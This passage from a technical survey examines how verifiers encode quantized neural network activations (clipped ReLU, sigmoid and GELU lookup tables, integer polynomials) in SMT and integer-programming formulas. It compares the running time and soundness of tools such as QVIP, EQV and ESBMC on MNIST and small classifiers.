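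The paper's list of cases appears to contain a misprint that would affect a reimplementation of this step. The list replaces the activation with r whenever ub ≥ 0 and lb ≤ 2ᴺ − 1, but the second row of the table meets that condition, so the formula would allow a negative output. The condition should be lb ≥ 0 and ub ≤ 2ᴺ − 1.

The bounds also show how many bits each variable needs. For a signed variable the number is

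b = 1 + log₂(max(|lb|, |ub|) + 1)

rounded up. For the inputs 50 and 20, the sum before the shift lies between 110 and 120. This gives 1 + log₂(121) = 7.92, or 8 bits, whereas the safe width for two products of 8-bit numbers is 18 bits. By Brain's estimate of 14 clauses per bit, each addition shrinks from about 252 clauses to 112. The product 3 · 50 = 150 does not fit into 8 signed bits, but this does no harm. The wraparound cancels as long as the final sum fits.

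The last simplification reduces the number of multiplications. One neuron usually feeds many others, so the formula multiplies its output x by many constant weights. Henzinger and colleagues sort these weights by absolute value and reuse earlier products where they can. If the weights are 3, −3, 5, 6 and 12, the formula needs multiplications only for 3x and 5x. It gets −3x by negating 3x, and 6x and 12x by shifting 3x left by one and two places.

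Low bit widths make such matches common. Two random 8-bit weights are equal with a probability of about 0.4 percent, and shorter weights match more often. Ignoring its sign, every nonzero 6-bit weight is one of 16 odd numbers times a power of two. If the verifier combined negation with shifting, a value that feeds 64 neurons would therefore need at most 16 multiplications.

### What each step gained

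Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on 391 MNIST images, about a hundred for each radius. They describe the network as having 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, ten outputs and 6-bit arithmetic. The baseline was the balanced encoding of Giacobbe and colleagues, solved by Boolector with either Lingeling or CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. The table shows the share of images for which each method determined whether the network was robust.

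| ε | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | With all simplifications (CaDiCaL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for a solved image fell from 2,798 seconds with the stronger baseline to 5 seconds. The advertised speed-up of three orders of magnitude holds only against the Lingeling version, whose median was 8,803 seconds. These medians probably understate the gain, because they leave out timeouts and the new method solved many images on which the baselines timed out. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing pictures, the new method solved 87.4, 81.1, 62.8 and 40.9 percent of images, against 50.6, 7.8, 2.3 and 0 percent for the stronger baseline.

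These results may come from a smaller network than the paper describes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, reran the SMT verifier on the network from that paper and got almost the same shares: 100, 93.9, 72.9 and 54.6 percent. But they list the network as having a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. They also trained their own 6-bit network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, on which the SMT verifier, given two hours per image, solved 42 percent of the images at ε = 1, 6 percent at ε = 2 and none at larger radii. Differences in training could explain part of the gap, but the published shares are still not a safe prediction for another network with two hidden layers.

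Henzinger and colleagues then switched off one technique at a time. The times below cover only the solved images.

| Configuration | Images solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| Without reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| Without minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| Without branch removal | 88 | 83.2 h |
| Without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Branch removal accounts for nearly all of the gain. Without it, the verifier solved 88 images, fewer than the 115 that the stronger baseline solved with no simplifications, so the other two techniques seem to hinder the solver without branch removal. Boolector first tries a quick local search and turns to bit-blasting only if that fails. Narrower variables and shared products make the Boolean circuit smaller, but Henzinger and colleagues suggest that they may also make the local search less effective by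 tying variables together.

The most valuable step in the experiment thus relies on an activation function with only three cases: zero, the unchanged input and the cap.

### Why straight pieces help

Verifiers for real-valued networks benefit from straight pieces in a related way. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends Reluplex, a solver for real-valued ReLU networks, to networks with one-bit values. Such a solver separates the weighted sums, which are linear constraints that linear programming solves in polynomial time, from the activation functions, which make the whole problem NP-complete.

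When the solver cannot satisfy an activation constraint by small corrections, it splits the constraint into cases. For a ReLU with input b and output f, it first adds the constraints b ≥ 0 and f = b. If these lead to a contradiction, it backtracks and tries b ≤ 0 and f = 0 instead. In both cases, the constraints are linear. The solver does not need to split if it has already derived a bound that fixes the sign of b, such as b ≥ 3. Amir and colleagues treat the sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, in the same way.

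Each undecided neuron multiplies the number of cases by its number of pieces. Six undecided neurons with three pieces each give at most 3⁶ = 729 combinations. With the 13 steps of the quantized sigmoid S from the example network, they would give up to 13⁶, or about 4.8 million. Solvers discard most combinations without examining them, so these are upper limits, not predictions of running time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes case splitting as typical for piecewise-linear activations, with one set of linear constraints per segment, but adds that it has also worked for general activations.

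Henzinger and colleagues point out that linear programming works well for real-valued ReLU networks but becomes extremely inefficient for quantized ones because rounding creates many steps. In a bit-vector solver, however, the shift and the equation y = r on the sloped piece of the ReLU only rename bits, so once the bounds place a neuron on that piece, its activation adds no clauses to the formula. On the flat pieces, the output is a constant, so the solver can also simplify the next layer.

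### What remains with a curved activation

Interval bounds are less useful with a curved activation than with a ReLU. In the example network at the input (5, 3) with ε = 1, u₁ lies between 0 and 4 and u₂ between −2 and 2. If the neurons used a ReLU capped at 7, the first activation would simplify to u₁ and the second to max(0, u₂). With the sigmoid table S, the bounds exclude 11 of the 16 entries for each neuron, leaving the outputs 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13 for the first and 4, 6, 8, 9 and 11 for the second. The solver still has to choose among these outputs, and no expression as short as y = u₁ can replace the list.

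The choice disappears only where the function is flat over the whole interval. For an 8-bit sigmoid with an input scale of 1/16, this can happen often near the ends of the input range. All inputs from −128 to −100 give the smallest output and all inputs from 83 to 127 give the largest, which together account for 74 of the 256 table entries. A network could therefore keep much of the benefit if its neurons mostly saturate, but would lose most of it if they stay near zero.

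| Step | What it needs from the activation | With a curved activation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summation | Nothing | Works unchanged |
| Reuse of multiplications | Nothing | Works unchanged |
| Minimal bit allocation | Bounds on the output | Works, but GELU and SiLU can have their minimum inside the interval, so the verifier must look there too |
| Branch removal | Few pieces with short descriptions | Shortens the table, and removes the choice only on flat parts |

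Balanced summation still works with a curved activation, but branch removal becomes less effective. In the ablation, which used only the clipped ReLU, Boolector timed out at 7 bits and above without balanced summation, and branch removal raised the number of solved images from 88 to 318. The ablation therefore did not measure how much of that gain shorter tables would recover for a curved activation.

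### Integer programming

An integer linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for such programs are complete in principle, and two groups have used the commercial solver Gurobi on quantized ReLU networks. Their encodings differ greatly in how much they rely on straight pieces.

QVIP, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, describes the staircase directly. It gives each neuron one 0–1 variable for every possible output value, which makes 64 variables at 6 bits, and connects them with four constraints. Zhang and colleagues state the encoding for any piecewise constant function, although they apply it only to the ReLU. It would work for the sigmoid in the example network too. For u between 0 and 4, the constraints would be

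v₀ + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ = 1

y = 8v₀ + 9v₁ + 11v₂ + 12v₃ + 13v₄

u ≥ v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + 4v₄

u < v₀ + 2v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃ + 5v₄

If u is 2, the two inequalities force v₂ to be 1, and y is 11. Over the full range, the sigmoid needs 13 variables, while a clipped ReLU with 4-bit outputs needs 16. The sigmoid's curve does not make the program larger in this encoding, and the restriction to ReLU is a choice about which networks to test.

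QVIP also uses interval bounds, but to shorten the list of steps rather than to pick a straight piece. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a neuron computes (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, with x₁ between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. After rounding and clipping, the output lies between 0 and 8, so 9 of the 64 variables remain. The same pruning would work for a sigmoid.

On the 6-bit network from the SMT experiments, QVIP solved every image at all four radii within two hours per image, using a single thread. On the network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, it solved 98, 85.7, 43.8 and 20.4 percent of the images at those radii. On the smaller network at radius 2, the SMT verifier took 3,388 seconds in total for the images it solved, and QVIP took 1.55 seconds for the same images. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many if-then-else operations and the bit-vector representation slow down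 the SMT solver. If they are right, an encoding that describes every step of the staircase can be faster to solve than one that describes the ReLU's three pieces in bit-vectors.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, use the straight pieces directly. Their verifier, EQV, models the quantization scheme of the software library PyTorch, with its scales and zero points. It also avoids the real-valued variables in an earlier encoding by Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022). Two inequalities handle rounding. If the scaled sum is 13.75, the rounded value q must satisfy

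q − 13.75 ≤ 0.5 and 13.75 − q < 0.5

so q can only be 14. These inequalities round halves up, so they match the device only if its code does the same or no sum falls exactly on a half.

EQV then clips q with one maximum and one minimum. For each of these, two 0–1 variables select the argument that determines the result, and a very large constant disables the constraint for the other argument. A ReLU adds nothing to the encoding, because the verifier can merge it with the clipping by raising the lower limit. Each neuron therefore needs four 0–1 variables at any bit width, whereas QVIP would need up to 256 at 8 bits before pruning. The encoding is this small only because the rounded value either passes through unchanged or hits a limit. A sigmoid would need extra variables to select the right step.

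Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 MNIST images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. At a radius of 4, on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, QVIP timed out on all 100 images, while their integer program alone timed out on seven. They warn that the comparison is only for reference, because QVIP does not support PyTorch's scheme and the two networks had somewhat different weights and arithmetic. The result still suggests that a short description of the activation helps an integer-programming solver too.

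Interval analysis again helped most at small radii. On a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, it cut the number of timeouts from 95 to 8 at radius 4, but only from 99 to 96 at radius 12. Part of the gain came from images that the bounds alone proved robust, rather than from simpler activations. The complete EQV system also includes a gradient-based search for attacks. With a limit of 30 minutes per image, it reached a verdict on 89 percent of the images at radius 4 but only 18 percent at radius 8 for its largest network, which had two hidden layers of 512 neurons.

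### Verifiers from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has begun to cover curved activations, but it usually lacks either integer arithmetic or an exact encoding. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes an SMT method for verifying a network again after compression, and its encoding uses the ReLU. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who change bits of the stored weights. It assumes that only the weights are integers and that the device converts them back to floating point before computing, so it does not cover integer arithmetic.

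*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general treatment. It writes the verification problem as a mixed-integer program for specialized optimization hardware. For activations made of straight or constant pieces, the encoding is exact and complete. It numbers the pieces in binary, so a function with κ pieces needs ⌈log₂ κ⌉ binary variables, which is two for the clipped ReLU, four for the 13 steps of S and eight for a table with 256 steps. The encoding also needs a continuous variable for every step, so a curved activation with many steps still makes the program larger.

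For sigmoid and GELU, Li and colleagues bound the curve between a lower and an upper step function and narrow the steps until the bounds are tight enough. This method is complete only in the limit, and only for networks that are robust with some margin. A quantized sigmoid is already a step function, so their exact encoding could in principle represent it. However, their model does not round sums to integers, which a verifier for deployed code would have to do.

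Chernobrovkin and colleagues use a logic that describes quantized graph networks with arbitrary activation functions, and they proved that verification is decidable. Their prototype searches for counterexamples among graphs of limited size. For use with SMT solvers, however, they list ReLU as exactly expressible and GELU as not, because, they say, these solvers natively support only piecewise-linear functions. This limitation applies to GELU as a formula over the real numbers, not to GELU implemented as an 8-bit lookup table.

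## Encoding the activation as a lookup table

A verifier can write the entries of a device's activation table into a formula as comparisons between bit-vectors, without using a theory of real functions. The possible encodings differ in how many constraints they use and in how a solver works through them.

### Writing a table as a formula

The simplest encoding compares the input with one entry after another. In SMT-LIB, the quantized sigmoid S of the example network becomes

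```
(define-fun S ((u (_ BitVec 4))) (_ BitVec 4)
  (ite (= u #x8) #x0     ; u = -8
  (ite (= u #x9) #x0     ; u = -7
  (ite (= u #xa) #x1     ; u = -6
  ...
  (ite (= u #x6) #xe     ; u = 6
       #xf)))...)        ; u = 7
```

The expression (ite c a b) means "a if c holds, otherwise b". Each hexadecimal digit after #x stands for four bits, and the digits from 8 to f represent the inputs from −8 to −1. The chain has 15 tests for its 16 entries, because the last entry applies when all the tests fail.

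Bit-blasting turns every test into a small circuit that compares four bits with a constant, and every ite into a switch. Each of the four output bits then becomes a Boolean function of the four input bits. The highest output bit is the negated sign bit of u, because S(u) is at least 8 exactly when u is not negative. The lower bits need longer expressions.

Neighbouring entries often have the same output, so a shorter chain can test only the places where the output changes:

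```
(ite (bvslt u #xa) #x0   ; u < -6
(ite (bvslt u #xc) #x1   ; u < -4
(ite (bvslt u #xd) #x2   ; u < -3
...
(ite (bvslt u #x7) #xe   ; u < 7
     #xf)))...)
```

Here bvslt means signed "less than". S has 12 jumps, so 12 comparisons replace the 15 tests. The saving is larger for an 8-bit sigmoid with an input scale of 1/16. Its table has 256 entries but only 118 different outputs, so 117 comparisons are enough. The chain also works for GELU, whose output falls before it rises.

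For a function that never decreases, the verifier can instead state each threshold as an equivalence:

```
(assert (= (bvuge y #x9) (bvsge u #x1)))
```

The output y is at least 9 exactly when the input u is at least 1. Fifteen such constraints, one for each output from 1 to 15, define S completely. They make it easy to infer bounds on the input from bounds on the output. Once the solver has established that y ≥ 9, a single constraint gives u ≥ 1. With one test per entry, it would have to exclude each of the nine inputs from −8 to 0.

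A third option is an array, a stored list that the solver can read at any index:

```
(declare-const T (Array (_ BitVec 4) (_ BitVec 4)))
(assert (= (select T #x8) #x0))
(assert (= (select T #x9) #x0))
...
(assert (= (select T #x7) #xf))
(assert (= y1 (select T u1)))
(assert (= y2 (select T u2)))
```

The encoding defines the table once, with 16 constraints, and each neuron adds one read from it. An uninterpreted function, whose only built-in property is that equal inputs give equal outputs, works the same way. The verifier declares S as a function without a definition, fixes its 16 values, and writes (S u1) in place of the read.

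Solvers handle table reads either eagerly or lazily. An eager solver replaces every read with a new variable and, for every pair of reads, adds a constraint that the values are equal if the indices are equal. With 16 table entries and two neurons, this gives one constraint between the two neurons and 32 between neurons and entries, so the solver has copied the table for each neuron even though the file contains it only once.

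A lazy solver, such as Boolector, leaves these constraints out at first and adds one only when a candidate solution violates it. For example, if a candidate sets u₁ to 2 and y₁ to 15, the solver adds the constraint that y₁ is 11 whenever u₁ is 2, then continues searching. This saves work if the search visits only a few table entries, but in the worst case the solver adds the whole table for every neuron.

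A missing entry also affects the encodings differently. In an array, the solver may choose any value for it, which can produce a false attack but never a false proof. In a chain of tests, the missing input falls through to the last value, which can produce either. A verifier should therefore delete entries from the chain only if the neuron provably cannot reach them.

### The example network as a query

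At the input (5, 3) with radius 1, u₁ lies between 0 and 4 and u₂ between −2 and 2, so the query needs only five table entries for each neuron. The clipping disappears because both ranges lie between −8 and 7, and four bits are enough for every value. The complete robustness query is short:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 4))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 4))
(define-fun u1 () (_ BitVec 4) (bvsub x1 x2))
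(define-fun u2 () (_ BitVec 4) (bvsub (bvadd x1 x2) #x8))
(define-fun A () (_ BitVec 4) (bvadd #x1
  (ite (= u1 #x0) #x8 (ite (= u1 #x1) #x9
  (ite (= u1 #x2) #xb (ite (= u1 #x3) #xc #xd))))))
(define-fun B () (_ BitVec 4)
  (ite (= u2 #xe) #x4 (ite (= u2 #xf) #x6
  (ite (= u2 #x0) #x8 (ite (= u2 #x1) #x9 #xb)))))
(assert (and (bvuge x1 #x4) (bvule x1 #x6)))
(assert (and (bvuge x2 #x2) (bvule x2 #x4)))
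(assert (bvule A B))
(check-sat)
```

The last assertion is the negated property, that A is not above B. Interval bounds alone cannot refute it, because A lies between 9 and 14 and B between 4 and 11. The two shortened tables allow 25 combinations of entries, and only three of them satisfy A ≤ B:

| u₁ | u₂ | A | B | Why no allowed input reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | x₂ would have to be 4.5 |
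| 0 | 2 | 9 | 11 | x₂ would have to be 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | x₂ would have to be 4.5 |

The last column follows from u₁ − u₂ = 8 − 2x₂. The answer is therefore "unsat", and the network is robust. With radius 2, x₂ may be 5, and the second row becomes the attack at (5, 5).

The pruning weakens quickly as the radius grows. At radius 2, 9 entries remain for each neuron. At radius 3, 12 remain for the first neuron and 13 for the second, so the bounds exclude almost nothing.

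### How the formula grows

Henzinger and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The counts below are for a hypothetical version whose 96 hidden neurons use an 8-bit sigmoid with an input scale of 1/16. They are estimated from the table sizes, before any pruning.

| Encoding | Example table S, one neuron | 8-bit sigmoid, 96 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped ReLU, for comparison | 2 comparisons | 192 comparisons |
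| One test per entry | 16 rows | 24,576 rows |
| Thresholds | 12 comparisons | 11,232 comparisons |
| Array | 16 constraints, 1 read | 256 constraints, 96 reads |

An eager solver would expand the array into the same 24,576 rows and add 4,560 constraints for pairs of neurons.

These numbers are large next to 192 comparisons but small next to the weighted sums. If each row takes one clause per output bit, the tables add about 200,000 clauses. By Brain's estimate of 14 clauses per bit, the network's roughly 52,500 additions take almost 12 million clauses if the sums are 16 bits wide. The tables would then make up less than 2 percent of the formula.

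However, the size of an encoding is a poor predictor of running time. The comparisons of a clipped ReLU are an even smaller part of the formula, yet Henzinger and colleagues gained more from removing them than from anything else they tried. The solver has three cases to consider for an undecided ReLU neuron, but 118 different outputs for a sigmoid neuron with the full table. The tables probably slow the solver more through these choices than through the clauses they add.

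Interval bounds reduce the number of choices mainly in the first hidden layer. If they left five sixteenths of every table, as in the example network, 7,680 of the 24,576 rows would remain. They usually rule out fewer entries in later layers. Suppose the example network had another neuron that computed S(u₁) − S(u₂), clipped the result to the range from −8 to 7 and looked it up in the same table. Over the box with radius 1, S(u₁) lies between 8 and 13 and S(u₂) between 4 and 11, so the difference lies between −3 and 9, or between −3 and 7 after clipping. This leaves 11 of the 16 entries, although the nine possible inputs produce only the differences 0, 3, 5, 6 and 7.

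Interval arithmetic treats neurons' outputs as independent even though they depend on the same inputs, and a neuron with 64 inputs adds up the resulting errors from all 64. Once the interval covers the activation's whole input range, the formula must again include all 256 rows of the table.

### Tables that sample the real function

Published experiments with table encodings mostly use a different kind of table. In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) verified small networks with tanh and sigmoid activations in fixed-point arithmetic. They computed their tables by sampling the real functions at regular intervals rather than taking them from a device.

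The method treats the network as a C program. An "assume" statement restricts the inputs to the allowed region, and an "assert" statement contains the property to prove. The program Frama-C computes an interval for every variable, and the method adds these intervals as further assumptions. The model checker ESBMC then translates the C program into a formula over bit-vectors, arrays and uninterpreted functions and passes it to an SMT solver.

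Sena and colleagues also derived how many samples a table needs. If the function changes by at most λ per unit of input, a table over an interval of length L has an error of at most ε when the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ 1 + Lλ/ε

In this formula, ε is the table error, not the robustness radius. N evenly spaced samples, including both ends, are L/(N − 1) apart. Between neighbouring samples, the function changes by at most λ times that distance, so the error is at most ε if λL/(N − 1) ≤ ε.

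The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25. Between −20 and 20, a table with an error of at most 0.01 therefore needs

1 + 40 · 0.25/0.01 = 1,001

samples. Outside this interval, the sigmoid is so close to 0 or 1 that a constant is enough. If the table always used the nearest sample, the largest distance to a sample would be half a gap, and 501 samples would do.

A table that approximates the real sigmoid can thus be larger than one that describes the device exactly. The exact table for an 8-bit device has 256 entries, while an approximate table with an error of 0.01, more than two steps of an 8-bit output, has 1,001. Reducing the error to half a step takes 5,121 samples, according to the formula.

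An earlier version of the method appears in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (Sena, Alves and colleagues, 2020). Its sigmoid table has 4,000 entries from −20 to 20, and the program computes the index as 100u + 2,000. Each branch also contains an assumption about the index to help the solver. In the published pseudocode, the assumption in the branch for an index of at least 4,000 wrongly requires an index of at least 4,001. A verifier ignores every run that violates an assumption, so it would never examine an activation input of exactly 20. This case is rare, but a wrong bound can hide an attack and make a verifier unsound.

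### What happens when the table becomes finer

Sena and colleagues used two networks to test how the table's resolution affects the verdict. Iris classifies flowers by species from four measurements and has seven hidden neurons with tanh activations and three outputs. Vocalic recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images and has hidden layers of ten and four neurons, five outputs and sigmoid activations. They checked 27 properties of Iris and 25 of Vocalic, each at word lengths of 8, 16 and 32 bits, for 81 and 75 cases respectively.

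The tables covered inputs from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, which gave about 120, 1,200 or 12,000 entries. The output was constant outside this range.

| Input resolution | Iris: proved | Iris: attack found | Iris: timeout | Vocalic: proved | Vocalic: attack found | Vocalic: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decimal | 72 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 54 | 0 |
| Two decimals | 72 | 9 | 0 | 22 | 53 | 0 |
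| Three decimals | 70 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 0 | 55 |

Going from one decimal to two changed only one verdict, on a Vocalic property that the verifier found an attack on with one decimal but proved with two. With three decimals, all 62 properties that had attacks timed out, while 90 of the 94 proofs still succeeded. Sena and colleagues set no limit on time or memory and attribute the timeouts to memory use on a machine with 128 gigabytes.

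The proofs probably survived because they depended less on the table. The intervals from Frama-C sped up the cases that ended in a proof by up to a factor of 100, but had no visible effect on those that ended in an attack. When the intervals are almost enough to prove robustness, the solver hardly needs to check individual table entries, but to construct an attack, it has to find a consistent entry for every neuron.

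The finest table was also less accurate than expected from its resolution. The true sigmoid is 0.0025 at −6, but the table returns 0 for all inputs below −6. This error is as large as the error bound for two decimals, 0.25 · 0.01 = 0.0025. For the sigmoid, the third decimal therefore made the table ten times longer without lowering the worst-case error. A wider range with two decimals would have used the same memory better.

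For their other experiments, Sena and colleagues chose a resolution of two decimals, the finest that did not cause many timeouts. They ran the attacks on a MATLAB version of the networks with the real activation functions, and every attack worked. This is good evidence for the attacks, but they did no corresponding check of the proofs. They also give the resolution as three decimals when describing the method's limitations, which conflicts with their description of the experiments.

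### When the verdict holds for the deployed network

The table encoding is complete for the deployed network if the table contains the activation output that the device computes for every possible input, and the rest of the formula matches the device's integer arithmetic. The search is then finite, as it is for a ReLU network.

If the table is sampled, the method is complete only for the approximate network that uses it, and either verdict can be wrong for the deployed network. Suppose a verifier for the example network stored only the even entries of S and rounded odd inputs down. At the input (11, 5), u₁ is 6 and u₂ is 7 after clipping. The deployed network gives both classes a score of 15, so A does not win. The coarse table returns 14 for both neurons, which gives A a score of 15 and B a score of 14, so the verifier would wrongly report that A wins.

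A small table error does not prevent this, because any error can push a true value near the boundary between two output levels to the other side. The sample-count formula bounds only the error of one activation, and Sena and colleagues do not extend it to the network's final scores. They call their approach sound, but also write that they cannot exclude false attacks or false proofs, especially when the table's resolution does not match the quantization. The second statement is the accurate one, because in their finest format, with 16 fractional bits, neighbouring numbers are 0.000015 apart, while the error bound of the two-decimal sigmoid table is more than 160 times larger.

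A verifier could make a sampled table sound by storing a lower and an upper bound for each entry and letting the solver choose any output between them. If the query is unsatisfiable, the proof covers every activation routine that stays within these bounds. If the solver finds an attack, it may rely on a value that the device never produces, so the attack has to be tested on the device. If the attack fails there, the answer is "unknown" until the bounds are tightened.

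Using the device's own table avoids all of this, and at least one tool allows it. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source program that implements the same approach. It accepts networks in several common formats as well as C code, inserts the intervals from Frama-C and replaces the activation functions with tables before calling ESBMC. The included tables for the sigmoid and tanh have an error of at most 0.002, slightly more than half a step of an 8-bit sigmoid output. Users can add tables for other functions, and could also supply the 256 values that a device stores.

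QNNVerifier requires one number format for the whole network, while a typical 8-bit network has a different scale in each layer and a wide register for its sums. The user would probably have to write the rescaling and the wide sums in C. Song and colleagues refer to the experiments of Sena and colleagues for results, so the tool provides no separate evidence about running time.

Devices that do not store a full table need a slightly more complex encoding. If the device applies a polynomial to a 32-bit sum, the verifier can use the list of thresholds. The interpolated 16-bit table in the TOSA standard requires two array reads and one multiplication of two unknown numbers. Both encodings are exact, but bit-blasting the multiplication takes a lot of computation.

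### Solvers, bounds and network size

The choice of solver made a large difference in the experiments of Sena and colleagues. Bitwuzla and Boolector took almost the same time. Yices was faster in most cases, sometimes by a factor of 100, and Z3 failed to finish most runs. This ranking is nearly the reverse of what Giacobbe and colleagues found for ReLU networks, where Boolector solved the 6-bit formulas and Yices2 ran out of time. Sena and colleagues suspect that Yices did well because their formulas contain arrays, which it handled better than any other solver at the time. Comparing the two studies can't confirm this, because they also differ in network size and in how they generate the formulas. It is still worth testing more than one solver when encoding activations as tables.

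Most of the other techniques that ESBMC offers had little effect:

| Technique | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Simplifying expressions | Essential: without it, every run exhausted the memory |
| Intervals from Frama-C | Up to 100 times faster, for proofs only |
| ESBMC's own interval analysis | Almost none |
| Removing code that cannot affect the property | Small gain |
| Propagating constants | None, because every input can vary |
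| Reusing facts from earlier solver calls | No gain |

Sena and colleagues attribute the difference between the two interval analyses to the fact that ESBMC's version handles only integer variables. They also rewrote the weighted sums by hand from sequential to balanced order. Apart from one additional timeout, this did not change the running times or verdicts, because ESBMC already rearranges sums.

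The solver slowed as the word length increased to about 15 bits, but beyond that the running time showed no clear trend. The verdicts changed most at short word lengths. For one property of the Iris network, the verifier gave a proof at 6 bits, an attack at 7, a proof at 8, attacks from 9 to 11, and proofs from 12 bits upwards. At 6 bits it proved every Iris property, probably because the network was so coarse. The sign and integer part use all six bits, leaving none for the fraction, so tanh can output only −1, 0 or 1, and the network may ignore most changes to its input.

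These networks are tiny. Vocalic has 19 neurons after the input layer, compared with 106 in the smaller MNIST network of Giacobbe and colleagues. In the 2020 study, Sena and colleagues ran 21 queries on a vowel network of the same size. The queries took about 47 hours on average, ranging from four hours to more than five days, and three timed out. The later study completed most of its runs in minutes. The improvement cannot be attributed to any single change, because the earlier queries limited the Euclidean distance between images, which requires squaring unknown numbers, while the later ones used boxes.

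The largest networks in the 2021 study do not use lookup tables. They are 45 ReLU networks with hundreds of neurons, taken from a collision-avoidance system for drones. ESBMC proved one property for all 45, while Marabou, a verifier for real-valued networks, timed out on 13. Sena and colleagues chose this property because it caused the fewest timeouts in the competing tools. The result shows that the translation through C can handle networks of this size, but not how long verification would take with hundreds of sigmoid tables.

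Chernobrovkin and colleagues also used ESBMC in their prototype for quantized graph networks. The prototype looks for a graph that the network accepts and that has a given number of vertices. They first tried it on a very small network with three layers, each with three inputs and three outputs.

| Vertices | Possible graphs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.09 s |
| 2 | 16 | 0.10 s |
| 3 | 512 | 0.8 s |
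| 4 | 65,536 | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 33.6 million | 10.4 s |
| 6 | 68.7 billion | 32.7 s |

The time grows much more slowly than the number of graphs, so the solver is not trying them one by one. A trained ReLU network was far harder, even though it had only one layer and a hidden dimension of two. The solver took 16.8 seconds for one vertex and 5,421 seconds (about an hour and a half) for two.

The prototype does not encode activations as tables. Chernobrovkin and colleagues list the sigmoid as requiring an approximation, although ESBMC had handled sigmoid tables four years earlier. Their networks are dynamically quantized, so the tables would not be fixed anyway. Even the ReLU version took over an hour for two vertices, so much of the difficulty in these queries must come from the sums and the unknown graph structure, which replacing the ReLU with a table would not change.

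## Encoding the activation by its formula in a richer theory

Some activation functions, such as the softmax and those in dynamically quantized networks, have no fixed lookup table of manageable size. A verifier then has to write the calculation itself into the formula. It can use floating-point numbers, products of unknown bit-vectors, or real numbers with an exponential function.

### Products of unknown integers

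The integer GELU of Kim and colleagues needs no new theory, because the bit-vector theory includes multiplication. At a scale of 0.01, and for integer inputs q from 0 to 250, their routine simplifies to

q · ((q − 251)² − 138,506)

With 32-bit numbers, this becomes

```
(define-fun t () (_ BitVec 32) (bvsub q #x000000fb))
(define-fun g () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvmul q (bvsub (bvmul t t) #x00021d0a)))
```

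The two hexadecimal constants equal 251 and 138,506. For q = 100 the result is −11,570,500, as in the earlier example. Each bvmul multiplies two unknowns.

Such a multiplication needs a much larger circuit than multiplication by a constant weight. *PolySAT* (2024), which describes a bit-vector procedure for the solver Z3, writes the product of p and q as the sum of 2ⁱ · pᵢ · q over all bits pᵢ of p. If p is the constant weight 6, or 110 in binary, only 4q + 2q remains, which takes two shifts and one addition. If p is an unknown three-bit number, all three shifted copies of q stay in the circuit. Each copy needs a gate per bit to switch it on or off, and summing the copies takes two additions. Multiplying two unknown 32-bit numbers requires 32 copies. By Brain's counts, the usual multiplier for them takes about as many clauses as 38 additions, while multiplying by 6 takes one addition.

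If the 96 hidden neurons of the previous section's hypothetical network used this GELU, and 32 bits were enough for every product, the 192 multipliers would add about 3.3 million clauses to the roughly 12 million for the weighted sums. That is a moderate increase, but SAT solvers are especially bad at reasoning about multipliers. Ordinary SAT solvers are based on resolution, a rule that derives a new clause from two existing ones. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difficulty by proving that, for most standard multiplier circuits, resolution has no small proof that (x · y) · z equals x · (y · z).

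Bitwuzla, cvc5 and Z3 avoid this particular problem by rewriting products into a standard order before bit-blasting, but they still use the circuit when rewriting is not enough. The theorem does not cover the GELU polynomial, in which every factor depends on the same unknown, but it makes long running times unsurprising for formulas with many multipliers.

A solver can also postpone building the full circuit. *An Incremental Abstraction Scheme for Solving Hard SMT-Instances over Bit-Vectors* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2020) describes an extension of Boolector that replaces multiplication, division and remainder with approximations and refines them only when necessary. The extension solved more unsatisfiable formulas, including seven whose status in the SMT-LIB collection had been unknown.

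For GELU, a verifier can avoid the multipliers by using the list of thresholds instead. The softmax has no such shortcut, because it exponentiates every score and divides each result by the total. With the integer exponential of Kim and colleagues, this takes a square and a shift by an unknown number of places for each score, followed by the divisions. To divide n by d, a solver can introduce a quotient m and a remainder r with

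n = m · d + r and 0 ≤ r < d

which contains another product of unknowns. Frohn and Giesl (2024), in *Satisfiability Modulo Exponential Integer Arithmetic*, developed a method for formulas that combine integer polynomials with exponentials. It could express the unknown shift as a power of two, but the fixed width of the device's registers would need extra constraints.

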